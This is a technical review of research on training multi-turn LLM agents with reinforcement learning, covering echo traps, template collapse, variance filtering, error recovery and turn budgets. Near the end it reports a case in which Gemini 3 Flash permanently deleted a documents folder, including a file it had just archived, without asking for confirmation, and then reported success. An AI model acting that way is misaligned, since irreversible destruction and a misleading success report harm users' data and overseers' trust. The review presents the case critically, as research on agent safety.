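RAGEN trains agents with StarPO (State-Thinking-Actions-Reward Policy Optimization), which treats a whole episode as one unit. On each turn, the agent writes a thought and then one or more moves. In each training round, the agent plays 16 episodes from each of eight starting states, and either PPO or GRPO updates the model. The model was Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, or 3 billion for WebShop.

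### The echo trap

In the bandit and Sokoban tasks, success rose early and then collapsed, though PPO collapsed later than GRPO in both. GRPO was steadier in FrozenLake, probably because slipping makes it hard for PPO's value function to predict returns. Neither method collapsed on WebShop.

The change in reasoning is clearest in the bandit task. Before training, the model associated Dragon with strength and reliability and Phoenix with speed and creativity in one reply, and guessed in another that Phoenix would give a higher reward. At step 150, the sampled replies all said the agent would choose Dragon, in nearly the same words and without a reason. Wang and colleagues named this the echo trap. Training makes a rewarded phrase more likely, so the phrase appears more often in the next batch of episodes, and training reinforces it again.

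Dragon is the better button, so the choice in these replies is correct, but the reasoning has been lost. A fixed answer does no harm in a task with one decision, but each Sokoban puzzle needs different moves. *GTR* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had already described a harmful case. An agent learning an arithmetic card game from images came to write that it should add "10" to its formula, and then added it, in quite different states of the game.

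The thoughts also became shorter, falling from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 steps in Sokoban. An agent trained without thoughts did about as well there (20.7%, compared with 21.5% with thoughts). In the bandit, however, agents that reasoned did better on new pairs of names, with 100% success compared with 81% for agents that didn't.

Wang and colleagues suspect that a reward for the outcome can't distinguish good reasoning from luck. In one Sokoban episode, the agent wrote about pushing the target, then got the box's direction wrong, but still pushed the box into place and earned a reward.

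### Warning signs and the first remedies

The most useful early warning was the standard deviation of rewards among attempts from the same starting state. In PPO training on FrozenLake, it dropped sharply at step 40, while the average reward did not fall until step 90. Erratic changes in entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the model's output is, were another sign. A spike in gradient size usually came too late to help, since agents rarely recovered afterwards.

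None of these signs is fully reliable. In Sokoban with PPO, the spread and the average reward fell together near step 10, which left no time to react. The spread also shrinks when training works and the agent succeeds every time.

Success rates can be misleading too. *EvoTrainer* (2026) describes a software-engineering agent whose validation score rose from 29.7% to 33.3% while its average episode grew from about 36 turns to 76. Over the same period, degenerate episodes, such as those that ran past 60 turns and still failed, rose from 23 to 194.

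To stabilize training, Wang and colleagues made several changes, and called the result StarPO-S:

- The program updates the model only on the quarter of starting states with the largest spread in rewards.
- A value function provides the baseline, as in PPO.
- The objective no longer penalizes the model for drifting away from its original version.
- PPO's upper clipping limit rises from 1.2 to 1.28. An action with a probability of 0.20 can then rise to 0.256, instead of 0.24, before the objective stops rewarding the increase.

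On FrozenLake with PPO, filtering out the quarter of starting states whose rewards varied least delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and filtering out half prevented it. The filter helped less with GRPO. It made little difference on WebShop, because rewards there already varied widely.

But stable training did not produce a strong agent. StarPO-S reached 20.3% on Sokoban and 21.8% on FrozenLake. Imitation training on a search program's solutions reached 74.6% on Sokoban and 23% on FrozenLake, so the StarPO-S agent had learned only a small part of what it could have on Sokoban.

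### Varied reasoning that ignores the input

In the echo trap, the replies to a single prompt become alike, and entropy falls. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes another failure, template collapse, in which the agent freely varies stock phrases that would suit any situation. Entropy does not reveal this failure because the agent's replies still vary.

Let X be the input, meaning everything in the model's context just before it reasons, and let Z be the reasoning it then writes. A standard identity from information theory splits the variety of the reasoning into two parts:

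H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

H(Z) is the entropy of the reasoning across all inputs. For thoughts with probabilities p, it equals −Σ p log₂ p, so four equally likely thoughts have an entropy of 2 bits. H(Z|X), the conditional entropy, is the average entropy of the reasoning when the input is fixed. I(X;Z), the mutual information, measures how much can be inferred about the input from the thought it produced.

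Suppose an agent faces one of two equally likely Sokoban puzzles, one where the box must go right and one where it must go down. Across both puzzles, the agent writes each of four different thoughts equally often. If the thoughts are generic, such as "I should get behind the box first", it may write all four in either puzzle. If they are specific, it writes two about pushing right in the first puzzle and two about pushing down in the second.

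| Thoughts | Total variety, H(Z) | Variety within one puzzle | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both puzzles draw on all four | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Each puzzle has its own two | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Identifying which of two puzzles the agent faced takes exactly one bit. A researcher who monitored only the variety within one puzzle would prefer the generic agent, because it scores 2 bits and the other agent scores 1.

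### Matching thoughts to prompts

Nobody can compute the mutual information exactly for long texts, so Wang and colleagues estimate it from the episodes that training already produces:

1. They take a batch of reasoning traces, such as 16 from each of eight prompts.
2. For every trace, they compute the probability that the model would write it after each of the eight prompts.
3. They guess that the trace came from the prompt that gives it the highest probability.
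4. The share of correct guesses is the retrieval accuracy.

If the reasoning ignores the input, the guesses are right only at the chance rate, which is 12.5% with eight prompts and 1.6% with 64. The test needs no second model, but it needs 1,024 probabilities for this batch of 128 traces.

A finer measure takes the logarithm of a trace's probability under its own prompt and subtracts the logarithm of its average probability over all the prompts. In the Sokoban example, a specific thought has a probability of 0.5 under its own puzzle and 0 under the other, for an average of 0.25. The difference is log₂ 0.5 − log₂ 0.25 = 1 bit. A generic thought has a probability of 0.25 under both, so the difference is 0. With real traces, the researchers also adjust for length and for variation between batches.

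During training without a filter, retrieval accuracy fell before task success did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different settings, the best version of the mutual-information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. Correlations this close to zero mostly indicate that entropy has little predictive value, although Wang and colleagues conclude that higher entropy goes with lower task success rather than higher.

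A correlation of +0.39 is only moderate, and some of the Sokoban runs go against the trend. One run, with training prompts selected by reply length, had a retrieval accuracy of 91% but a success rate of 16%. Another, trained only on prompts whose reward variance was at least a fifth of the highest, had an accuracy of 36% and a success rate of 45%. A thought can mention details of the puzzle and still be wrong, and the agent can act against a correct thought, as the bandit experiments with Gemma showed.

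Shorter reasoning is a weaker sign of template collapse than the paper suggests. Replies became shorter in all eight training runs it examined, including a Sokoban run that used the paper's remedy.

### The proposed cause

The training objective combines a reward for success, a penalty for drift from the original model (the KL penalty), and a bonus for varied output (the entropy bonus). The last two are regularization terms and don't depend on the reward.

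If every attempt at a prompt earns the same return, GRPO's advantages are all zero, but regularization continues to change the model. More generally, Wang and colleagues prove that for a prompt x,

size of the reward gradient ≤ C × √(variance of the returns for x)

where C depends on how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to its weights. They argue that when the returns barely differ, regularization dominates and gradually erases the differences between the model's responses to different inputs. The entropy bonus could do this by making each puzzle's thoughts more varied without making the puzzles' thoughts more distinct. In the Sokoban example, this would move the agent from the specific thoughts to the generic ones. The variety within one puzzle would rise from 1 bit to 2, the total would stay at 2, and the mutual information would fall to 0.

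When the researchers sorted prompts by the variance of their returns, the reward gradient grew with the variance while the regularization gradient stayed flat. They also trained four Sokoban agents, each on a different quarter of the prompts. The agents trained on the two highest-variance quarters had success rates of 21.1% and 19.5%, compared with 10.7% and 11.0% for those trained on the two lowest. Retrieval accuracy fell steadily across the four quarters, from 95% to 73%.

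Groups with no variance are common, at least outside agent tasks. *EP-GRPO* (2026) found them in 59% of the steps of a GRPO run on mathematics problems, and their share rose during training.

The evidence that variance matters is stronger than the evidence against regularization. An agent trained only on low-variance prompts has little to learn from, regardless of regularization. The KL penalty should, if anything, preserve the original model's dependence on the input, and an appendix to *RAGEN-2* proves that a model that stays close enough to the original keeps a similar mutual information. The mutual-information measures also stayed stable in runs the appendix describes where entropy or KL regularization was the intervention.

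GRPO also complicates the argument because it divides by the standard deviation of the returns. Suppose four Sokoban attempts fail with returns of −0.9, −1.0, −1.0 and −0.9, because two of them waste one more move than the others. Their advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1, the same as for two successes and two failures. The reward gradient does not vanish, but it reinforces a trivial difference. Wang and colleagues show that GRPO's normalization amplifies noise in this way when the variance is low.

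### Keeping the prompts whose returns vary

The remedy in *RAGEN-2* refines the filter from the first study. The program ranks the prompts in each batch by the variance of their returns, then keeps the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total variance. If eight prompts have variances of 6, 3, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, the total is 10 and the program keeps only the first two. If the variances were all equal, it would keep all eight. The first study's filter always kept the same fraction of prompts, however little the returns varied.

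The next table shows the highest success rate reached during training, without and with the filter. DAPO and Dr. GRPO are variants of GRPO. FrozenLake is much easier here than in the first study because the agent slips only 2% of the time. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target.

| Training | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Mathematics questions | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
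| PPO, 3 billion parameters | 12.9% → 28.9% | 67.0% → 77.9% | 92.6% → 93.2% | 97.9% → 97.9% |
| DAPO, 3 billion | 16.2% → 21.3% | 66.8% → 68.9% | 90.8% → 93.6% | 95.7% → 97.3% |
| GRPO, 3 billion | 12.1% → 21.1% | 70.9% → 67.9% | 91.2% → 92.4% | 95.7% → 97.9% |
| Dr. GRPO, 3 billion | 12.1% → 11.7% | 23.2% → 23.8% | 91.2% → 92.6% | 96.5% → 97.9% |
| PPO, 7 billion | 42.4% → 47.3% | 85.0% → 84.4% | 84.0% → 95.7% | 97.7% → 98.0% |

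The filter helped most on Sokoban, though the largest single gain came from a model that played FrozenLake from images, whose score rose from 19.5% to 79.0%. Many of the other changes were only a point or two, which could be chance with 512 test prompts. Filtering also shortened each training step by 26% to 41% in a Sokoban test, because the program computed gradients for fewer episodes.

The size of the filter's benefit is uncertain even on Sokoban. With 3-billion-parameter models, the gain ranges from 3 to 20 percentage points across the paper's own comparisons, except in the Dr. GRPO run, where the filter didn't help. Part of the gain may come from compensating for a lack of variety in the batch. When a batch had 16 attempts at each of eight puzzles, the filter raised the success rate from 15.6% to 23.6%, but a batch with one attempt at each of 128 puzzles also reached 23.6% without the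 filter. The best filtered result came from four attempts at each of 32 puzzles, where the filter raised the success rate from 24.2% to 27.4%.

Filtering works only if some prompts have much more informative returns than others. In one FrozenLake test with GRPO, the variance of returns was fairly similar across prompts, so the filter discarded useful data and success fell by 5 points. Random slipping also creates variance unrelated to the agent's choices. The filter helped in FrozenLake when up to half of the moves were random, but its advantage disappeared at 80% and above.

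The hardest tasks pose another problem. When a game rewards only success, a group in which every attempt fails has no reward variance. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counted how often prompts passed GRPO's usual filter, which removes only groups with identical rewards. The hardest prompts contributed to an average of 2.1 training steps per run, compared with 5.3 for easy ones, so an agent may get the least practice on the tasks it most needs to learn.

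*RC-GRPO* (2026) creates variance between attempts instead of selecting for it. It works with tool-calling agents that have already learned so much by imitation that their attempts are nearly identical. To make the attempts in a group differ, it varies a token in the prompt that stands for a reward level.

### When entropy rises and falls in cycles

Other researchers doubt that a lack of variety is the main cause of collapse. *Turn-PPO* (2025) reports that GRPO also collapsed in RAGEN's setup, but that the spread of rewards did not suggest that entropy collapse was the main reason. More diverse batches did not prevent the collapse. The paper attributes it to noisy advantage estimates and large differences between turns. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) lists further explanations for search agents. One is that successful and failed episodes share many actions, so penalizing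 the failures also suppresses correct behavior.

Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, develop a similar explanation from GRPO and GiGPO training on ALFWorld and WebShop. Entropy first fell as the agent learned the required format, then repeatedly rose sharply and fell again. They trace the rises to the model representing successful and failed episodes similarly. When two episodes have similar representations, an update that makes the failed one less likely also makes the successful one less likely.

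For a group of episodes, the average log probability changes at a rate proportional to

Σ Aⱼ × cⱼ

where Aⱼ is the advantage of episode j and cⱼ measures how closely its gradient aligns with those of the whole group. Suppose two successes have advantages of +1 and an alignment of 0.2, and two failures have advantages of −1 and an alignment of 0.5. The sum is 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6, so the group as a whole becomes less likely, including its successes. The lost probability spreads over other outputs, and entropy rises. The agent's attempts then become more diverse and interfere less with one another, so training can again concentrate on the successful ones. As these become similar, the cycle restarts.

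When entropy rose, the agents repeated sentences more often and chose product options that weren't on the page. If such an episode still earned a reward, training reinforced the behavior, which often persisted after entropy had fallen.

The remedy, SEAL, trains a small classifier to predict from the model's internal representations whether each token came from a successful episode. Training the classifier and the model together pushes the representations of successes and failures apart. SEAL improved the average result in all 16 combinations of model, training method and environment. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and GRPO, the success rate rose from 81.0% to 83.8% on ALFWorld and from 77.0% to 80.1% on WebShop. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had collapsed to 0% on WebShop reached 79.7% with SEAL.

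Both 2026 studies found that high entropy can accompany worse reasoning, but *RAGEN-2* attributes the harm to groups of episodes whose returns are almost equal, while Li and colleagues attribute it to groups that contain both successes and failures. The *RAGEN-2* filter keeps these mixed groups because their returns have high variance, so filtering alone may not prevent the cycles.

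## What multi-turn training improves and what it does not

Most of the training studies so far report only the share of tasks an agent finishes within a fixed turn limit. That share can rise because the agent makes fewer mistakes or because it recovers from more of them. The difference matters when turns are limited or a mistake can't be undone. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two effects in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* They concluded that training mainly improved recovery, and that the trained models' individual steps were on average no better than before.

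### Counting attempts and turns

Their measure comes from Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* Pass@(K,T) is the probability that at least one of K independent attempts succeeds when each attempt can last at most T turns. To estimate it for one task, researchers run n attempts with that turn limit and count the successes, c:

Pass@(K,T) = 1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

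C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K attempts out of n, so the fraction is the chance that K randomly drawn attempts all failed. If 2 of 10 attempts succeed, the estimate is 20% for K = 1 and 1 − 56/252 ≈ 78% for K = 5.

Allowing more attempts (a higher K) shows whether the agent can solve the task at all, and allowing more turns per attempt (a higher T) gives it more chances to use what it observes. More attempts cannot always replace more turns. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent that doesn't know the director has to search for the name and then for the nationality, so a hundred attempts with one search each don't help much.

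### How the lead depends on the turn limit

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on four tasks: FrozenLake without slipping, writing programs (DeepCoder-MT), calling software tools (BFCL) and querying databases (InterCode-SQL). In the programming task, the agent submitted a complete program each turn, read the test results and could then revise the program. The prompt always included the turn limit and the number of turns left.

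The table shows the percentage of tasks that the larger model solved in at least one of eight attempts, before and after training with GRPO.

| Task and full turn limit | 25% of the limit | 50% | 75% | Full limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (70) | 34.0 → 31.9 | 49.5 → 58.8 | 52.7 → 68.5 | 58.5 → 78.0 |
| DeepCoder-MT (10) | 42.8 → 31.5 | 51.6 → 54.5 | 54.6 → 60.8 | 56.8 → 66.5 |
| BFCL (24) | 4.8 → 3.8 | 23.2 → 27.5 | 29.4 → 39.0 | 37.8 → 45.0 |
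| InterCode-SQL (10) | 29.8 → 27.0 | 34.9 → 40.5 | 37.6 → 45.7 | 40.8 → 49.4 |

With a quarter of the turns, the trained model was behind on every task. The smaller model was behind on three and tied on the fourth. Most of these deficits are small enough to be chance, but the 11-point deficit on DeepCoder-MT is harder to attribute to chance.

The models failed even on tasks that could be solved within the tight limits. The programming and database tasks need only one correct submission. On FrozenLake and BFCL, both models scored well below the number of tasks that the researchers calculated were solvable within each limit.

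The reversal probably occurred because ordinary training always used the full turn limit. With ten turns, it makes sense to start with a rough program to find out which tests fail, but this is a poor opening with only two or three turns.

Training can improve an agent's results while reducing the number of steps it takes. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that a trained coding agent scored higher while its median run fell from 150 steps to 98 on one benchmark and from 102 to 78 on another. In *REDSearcher* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a search agent's average reward from 47.4 to 51.3 as its tool calls fell from about 101 to 90. These results are evidence against the idea that trained agents succeed only by taking more steps, but they don't show how the agents would perform under a strict limit, because both had room for long runs.

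### Scoring single steps

Zhu and colleagues compared individual decisions by testing the 4-billion-parameter model and its GRPO-trained version on the same states, half drawn from each model's episodes. Each model proposed 16 actions per state, and the researchers averaged the scores.

On FrozenLake, a program can compute the exact value of a move, which is the discounted return if the agent plays perfectly afterwards within its remaining turns. With a discount factor of 0.95, a direct move might be worth 0.90, a detour that adds two steps 0.81, and stepping into a hole 0. If 12 of the 16 proposals are the direct move and 4 are the detour, the model's score in that state is the average value, 0.88. In the programming task, the score was the share of unit tests the proposed program passed.

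The trained model scored higher than the untrained model in only 42.8% of the states on FrozenLake and 46.8% in the programming task, and its average score was no better. Its scores were furthest below the untrained model's at the start of an episode, but the gap narrowed and then reversed as the episode went on. During training on the programming task, the reward for whole episodes rose by 0.331 while the average step score fell by 0.097.

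The FrozenLake result is the more convincing of the two because the exact value accounts for everything that could follow. But that value assumes perfect play, and an agent that sometimes makes mistakes might be better off taking a longer path away from the holes. The unit-test score doesn't measure what a program's failures reveal, so a useful experiment could look like a bad step.

### Recovering from errors

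The comparison gave a different result in states just after a mistake. To create these states on FrozenLake, the researchers inserted a random move and kept the cases where it took the agent further from the goal. In the programming task, they had a small model alter the code and kept the versions that passed fewer tests. They describe both as stand-ins for real errors.

| Measure | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT |
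|---|---|---|
| Ordinary states where the trained model chose better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| States after an inserted error where it chose better | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Tasks finished after an inserted error, untrained model | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Tasks finished after an inserted error, trained model | 51.3% | 38.5% |

The trained model also finishes more tasks when nobody inserts an error, so the finishing rates are weaker evidence than the step scores. On FrozenLake, the best move depends only on the agent's position and remaining turns, so reaching a square by mistake doesn't make it harder to play from there. The difference is that the history in the prompt now includes a bad move. Sinha and colleagues found that planted errors in the history lowered a model's later accuracy, and training may make a model less sensitive to them.

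Zhu and colleagues also tested real errors, using 191 BFCL histories that contained a faulty tool call. The trained model corrected the call in its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the untrained model.

*ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) found much less improvement. A language model marked the errors in Qwen3-8B's episodes on BFCL and on a set of customer-service conversations. The untrained model made at least one error in 84% of episodes and later recovered from only 18.7% of its faulty steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the number of errors but left the recovery rate almost unchanged, nearly the reverse of Zhu and colleagues' result.

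The two studies used different training algorithms and measured recovery differently. Zhu and colleagues gave both models the same errors, while Li and Cai let each model make its own. When a model learns to avoid easy mistakes, the ones it still makes are those it has most trouble noticing, so its recovery rate could stay flat even if it had become better at repairing any given error.

Li and Cai therefore trained recovery directly. Their program finds a point where an agent went wrong or started repeating itself, restores the environment to its state after that point, and adds a hint from a stronger model. The agent continues from there, and training reinforces the new actions if they lead to a better result. The update leaves out the hint, so the agent has to learn to recover without it. The average score on the two benchmarks was 45.4%, compared with 41.3% after ordinary training and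 39.6% without training. The recovery rate was only about 2.5 percentage points higher than after ordinary training, so most of the gain probably came from something other than better recovery.

Recovery seems to help only when it is complete. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs with errors. Agents finished the task in 60.0% of the runs where they recovered from every error, 18.0% where they recovered from some, and 20.6% where they recovered from none. Easier tasks may account for part of this difference. Persistence can also hurt performance. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), agents trained with a longer horizon were better at tasks that required recovery but worse at some simple ones. In failed runs, the agent often wrote a working script, noticed a small formatting problem, and broke the script while trying to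 fix the formatting.

### Plausible actions in an improbable episode

Although its steps seem mostly ordinary, the trained model can solve tasks that the untrained model fails in many attempts. To find out how, Zhu and colleagues examined the probabilities that each model assigns to the text of an episode.

Suppose a successful episode consists of ten actions, and the untrained model gives each a probability of 0.5. Each action is unsurprising on its own, but the probability of all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. If training raises each probability to 0.8, the probability of the whole episode rises to 0.8¹⁰, or about 1 in 9.

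Measurements on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, follow this pattern. The researchers computed the negative log-likelihood of each action under the untrained model, which is higher for less expected actions. It averaged 12.20 for the trained model's actions and 10.25 for the untrained model's own, though the two distributions overlapped substantially. The researchers also summed the difference between the two models' log probabilities over whole episodes, this time including the reasoning. The sum reached about 228 in the trained model's successful episodes, compared with 26 in the untrained model's. A large gap remained when they compared episodes of similar length.

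This evidence supports their explanation less strongly than it first appears to. On average, a model gives its own text a higher probability than another model does, and the difference grows with the length of the text. Training could therefore produce this effect by changing the agent's phrasing without changing its strategy. The untrained model could also solve the task by another route or with different wording, so the probability it gives to one exact episode is not its chance of success. Sampling many attempts from it and counting the successes is a more direct test.

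### Does training extend what a model can do?

Zhu and colleagues ran that test with up to 128 attempts per task. At the full turn limit, the trained models stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew. The result also held on Terminal-Bench, with PPO and GiGPO, and with two models from other families.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, had found the opposite for problems that a model answers in a single turn. On mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but their untrained versions overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics set, an untrained 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. A manual check of the hardest solved problems found valid reasoning behind most of them, so lucky guesses didn't seem to explain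 the result. The untrained model also gave high probabilities to the trained model's answers. Yue and colleagues concluded that training made the model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, but narrowed the range of problems it could solve. They suggested that the lack of interaction with an environment might be one reason.

Zhai and colleagues tested that suggestion with a 7-billion-parameter model that could search a small collection of paragraphs. They counted how many of 100 questions of each kind the model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

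| Questions | Untrained | Imitation of expert searches | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

They present the last row as evidence that reinforcement learning extends ability when a task requires dependent steps. But GRPO gained only five questions there and lost one, and a split at least that uneven among six questions would occur by chance about 22% of the time. The evidence that GRPO did better than imitation is stronger. GRPO solved nine questions that the imitation-trained model missed, and that model solved only one that GRPO missed, though both trained on the same 200 questions. Imitation cut the variety of searches to about a third, while GRPO preserved it.

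On a single attempt at these questions, the GRPO model scored 33.5%, slightly below the untrained model's 36.3%. Neither gained much from a third search, so the trained model's advantage didn't come from longer episodes. The trained model mainly seemed to reason better about the paragraphs it found. Zhai and colleagues describe this as a shift of probability toward strategies that the untrained model already used occasionally.

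The dispute is about more than single-turn versus multi-turn training. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through single-turn training and found that some became solvable while others stopped being solvable, so the total can fall even when the model gains new abilities. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training narrows the range of problems a model can solve and prolonged training can widen it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used a teacher to help the model on problems near its limit, which raised success both on one attempt and across 256. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports success on spatial tasks where the untrained model failed however often it tried.

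Part of the disagreement is about what "extend" means. A language model gives almost any text a tiny probability, so in principle training only changes how likely a solution is. If training raises that probability from one in a million to one in ten, the model can do something it could not do in practice before. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that the size of the effect depends on the original model, the task and the length of training.

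### Better step rewards and varied turn limits

Zhu and colleagues tried two ways to make trained agents less dependent on a generous turn limit. The more direct one was to reward good steps. On FrozenLake, rewarding each move by its exact value kept performance steadier when turns were few. GiGPO, which compares actions taken from recurring states, also helped. With a quarter of the turns, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 38.4% of the maps after GiGPO training, 28.7% after GRPO and 30.3% with no training. With 8 billion parameters, however, the GiGPO-trained model only matched the untrained one.

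Neither approach is easy to apply to realistic tasks. Nobody can compute the exact value of a tool call, and an agent rarely submits the same program twice, so GiGPO has few recurring states to compare. Using a strong language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to rate each action from 0 to 10 did not help consistently.

The other remedy, BudgetMix, keeps the reward the same but varies the turn limit. For each group of attempts at a task, the program randomly picks a limit between 10% and 100% of the full one, in steps of 10%. On FrozenLake, the limit ranges from 7 to 70 turns. The agent sees the limit in its prompt and earns nothing if it runs out of turns. It therefore has to learn to get things right early when it has few turns, but can still learn to explore and fix mistakes when it has more.

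Across both model sizes and three training algorithms, BudgetMix beat ordinary training by an average of 7.5 percentage points at a quarter of the limit, 5.3 at half and 4.0 at three quarters. At the full limit it was about one point better. It also stopped the decline in step scores. BudgetMix changed only the range of limits, so much of the original weakness seems to have come from the training setup rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

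Cutting an attempt off at the limit may not be the best way to teach this. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven training objectives on everyday app tasks and the BabyAI grid world, with limits on turns, tool calls or tokens. Agents trained with a hard cutoff, much as in BudgetMix, fell short of the best method at each limit by an average of 7.6 percentage points. When attempts could run past the limit but earned no reward if they did, the shortfall was 3.3 points. The excess actions were then on record, so training could make them less likely. Penalizing overruns with a reward of −1 made agents respect the limit more often but solve fewer tasks within it, and the shortfall was 6.0 points.

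The agents trained with limits in mind saved turns by making more tool calls in each one. When given ten turns, those trained with three of the better objectives made about 1.9 tool calls per turn, while an agent rewarded only for finishing made about one. Even the agent rewarded only for finishing generally did better within the limits than the untrained model, so the reversal that Zhu and colleagues found does not always occur.

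*Elastic Horizon* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found that raising the turn limit during training stopped improving success beyond a certain number of turns, which depended on the task. Its method keeps adjusting the limit toward slightly more than the number of turns within which 90% of recent successful episodes finished. This used up to 25% fewer tokens per training step, but the method is designed to make training efficient and doesn't prepare an agent to work with fewer turns than it needs.

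### Actions that cannot be undone

The ability to recover from mistakes helps little if the first mistake is permanent. As a hypothetical example, suppose two agents attempt a ten-step task. The untrained agent makes a mistake on 4% of its steps, and the trained agent on 5%. If mistakes can be repaired, the untrained agent recovers in half of the episodes that contain one and the trained agent in 90%, so the untrained agent fails 17% of the time and the trained agent 4%. If mistakes can't be repaired, the untrained agent fails 34% of the time and the trained agent 40%. The trained agent is then the worse choice, even though it did far better in tests that allowed repairs.

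*Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early mistake can also limit what the agent can do later. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a case in which Gemini 3 Flash was instructed to archive one file and then permanently delete everything in a documents folder. The model deleted everything, including the archive it had just made, without asking for confirmation, and reported success. The example does not show that training caused this behavior, but the model could not have recovered the files, however skilled it was at repairing mistakes.

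Zhu and colleagues did not separately test tasks with irreversible mistakes. FrozenLake has one such mistake, falling into a hole, but its step scores combine falls with harmless detours, so they can't be used to tell whether the trained model fell more often. The step scores also come from only two tasks and mainly from one 4-billion-parameter model, and none of the trained models had more than 8 billion parameters. Much larger models may make so few errors on these four benchmarks that the pattern disappears, or they may show it only on longer tasks. For an agent that can send payments or delete records, it is more relevant to test how often its first action is right and whether it asks before doing something permanent.
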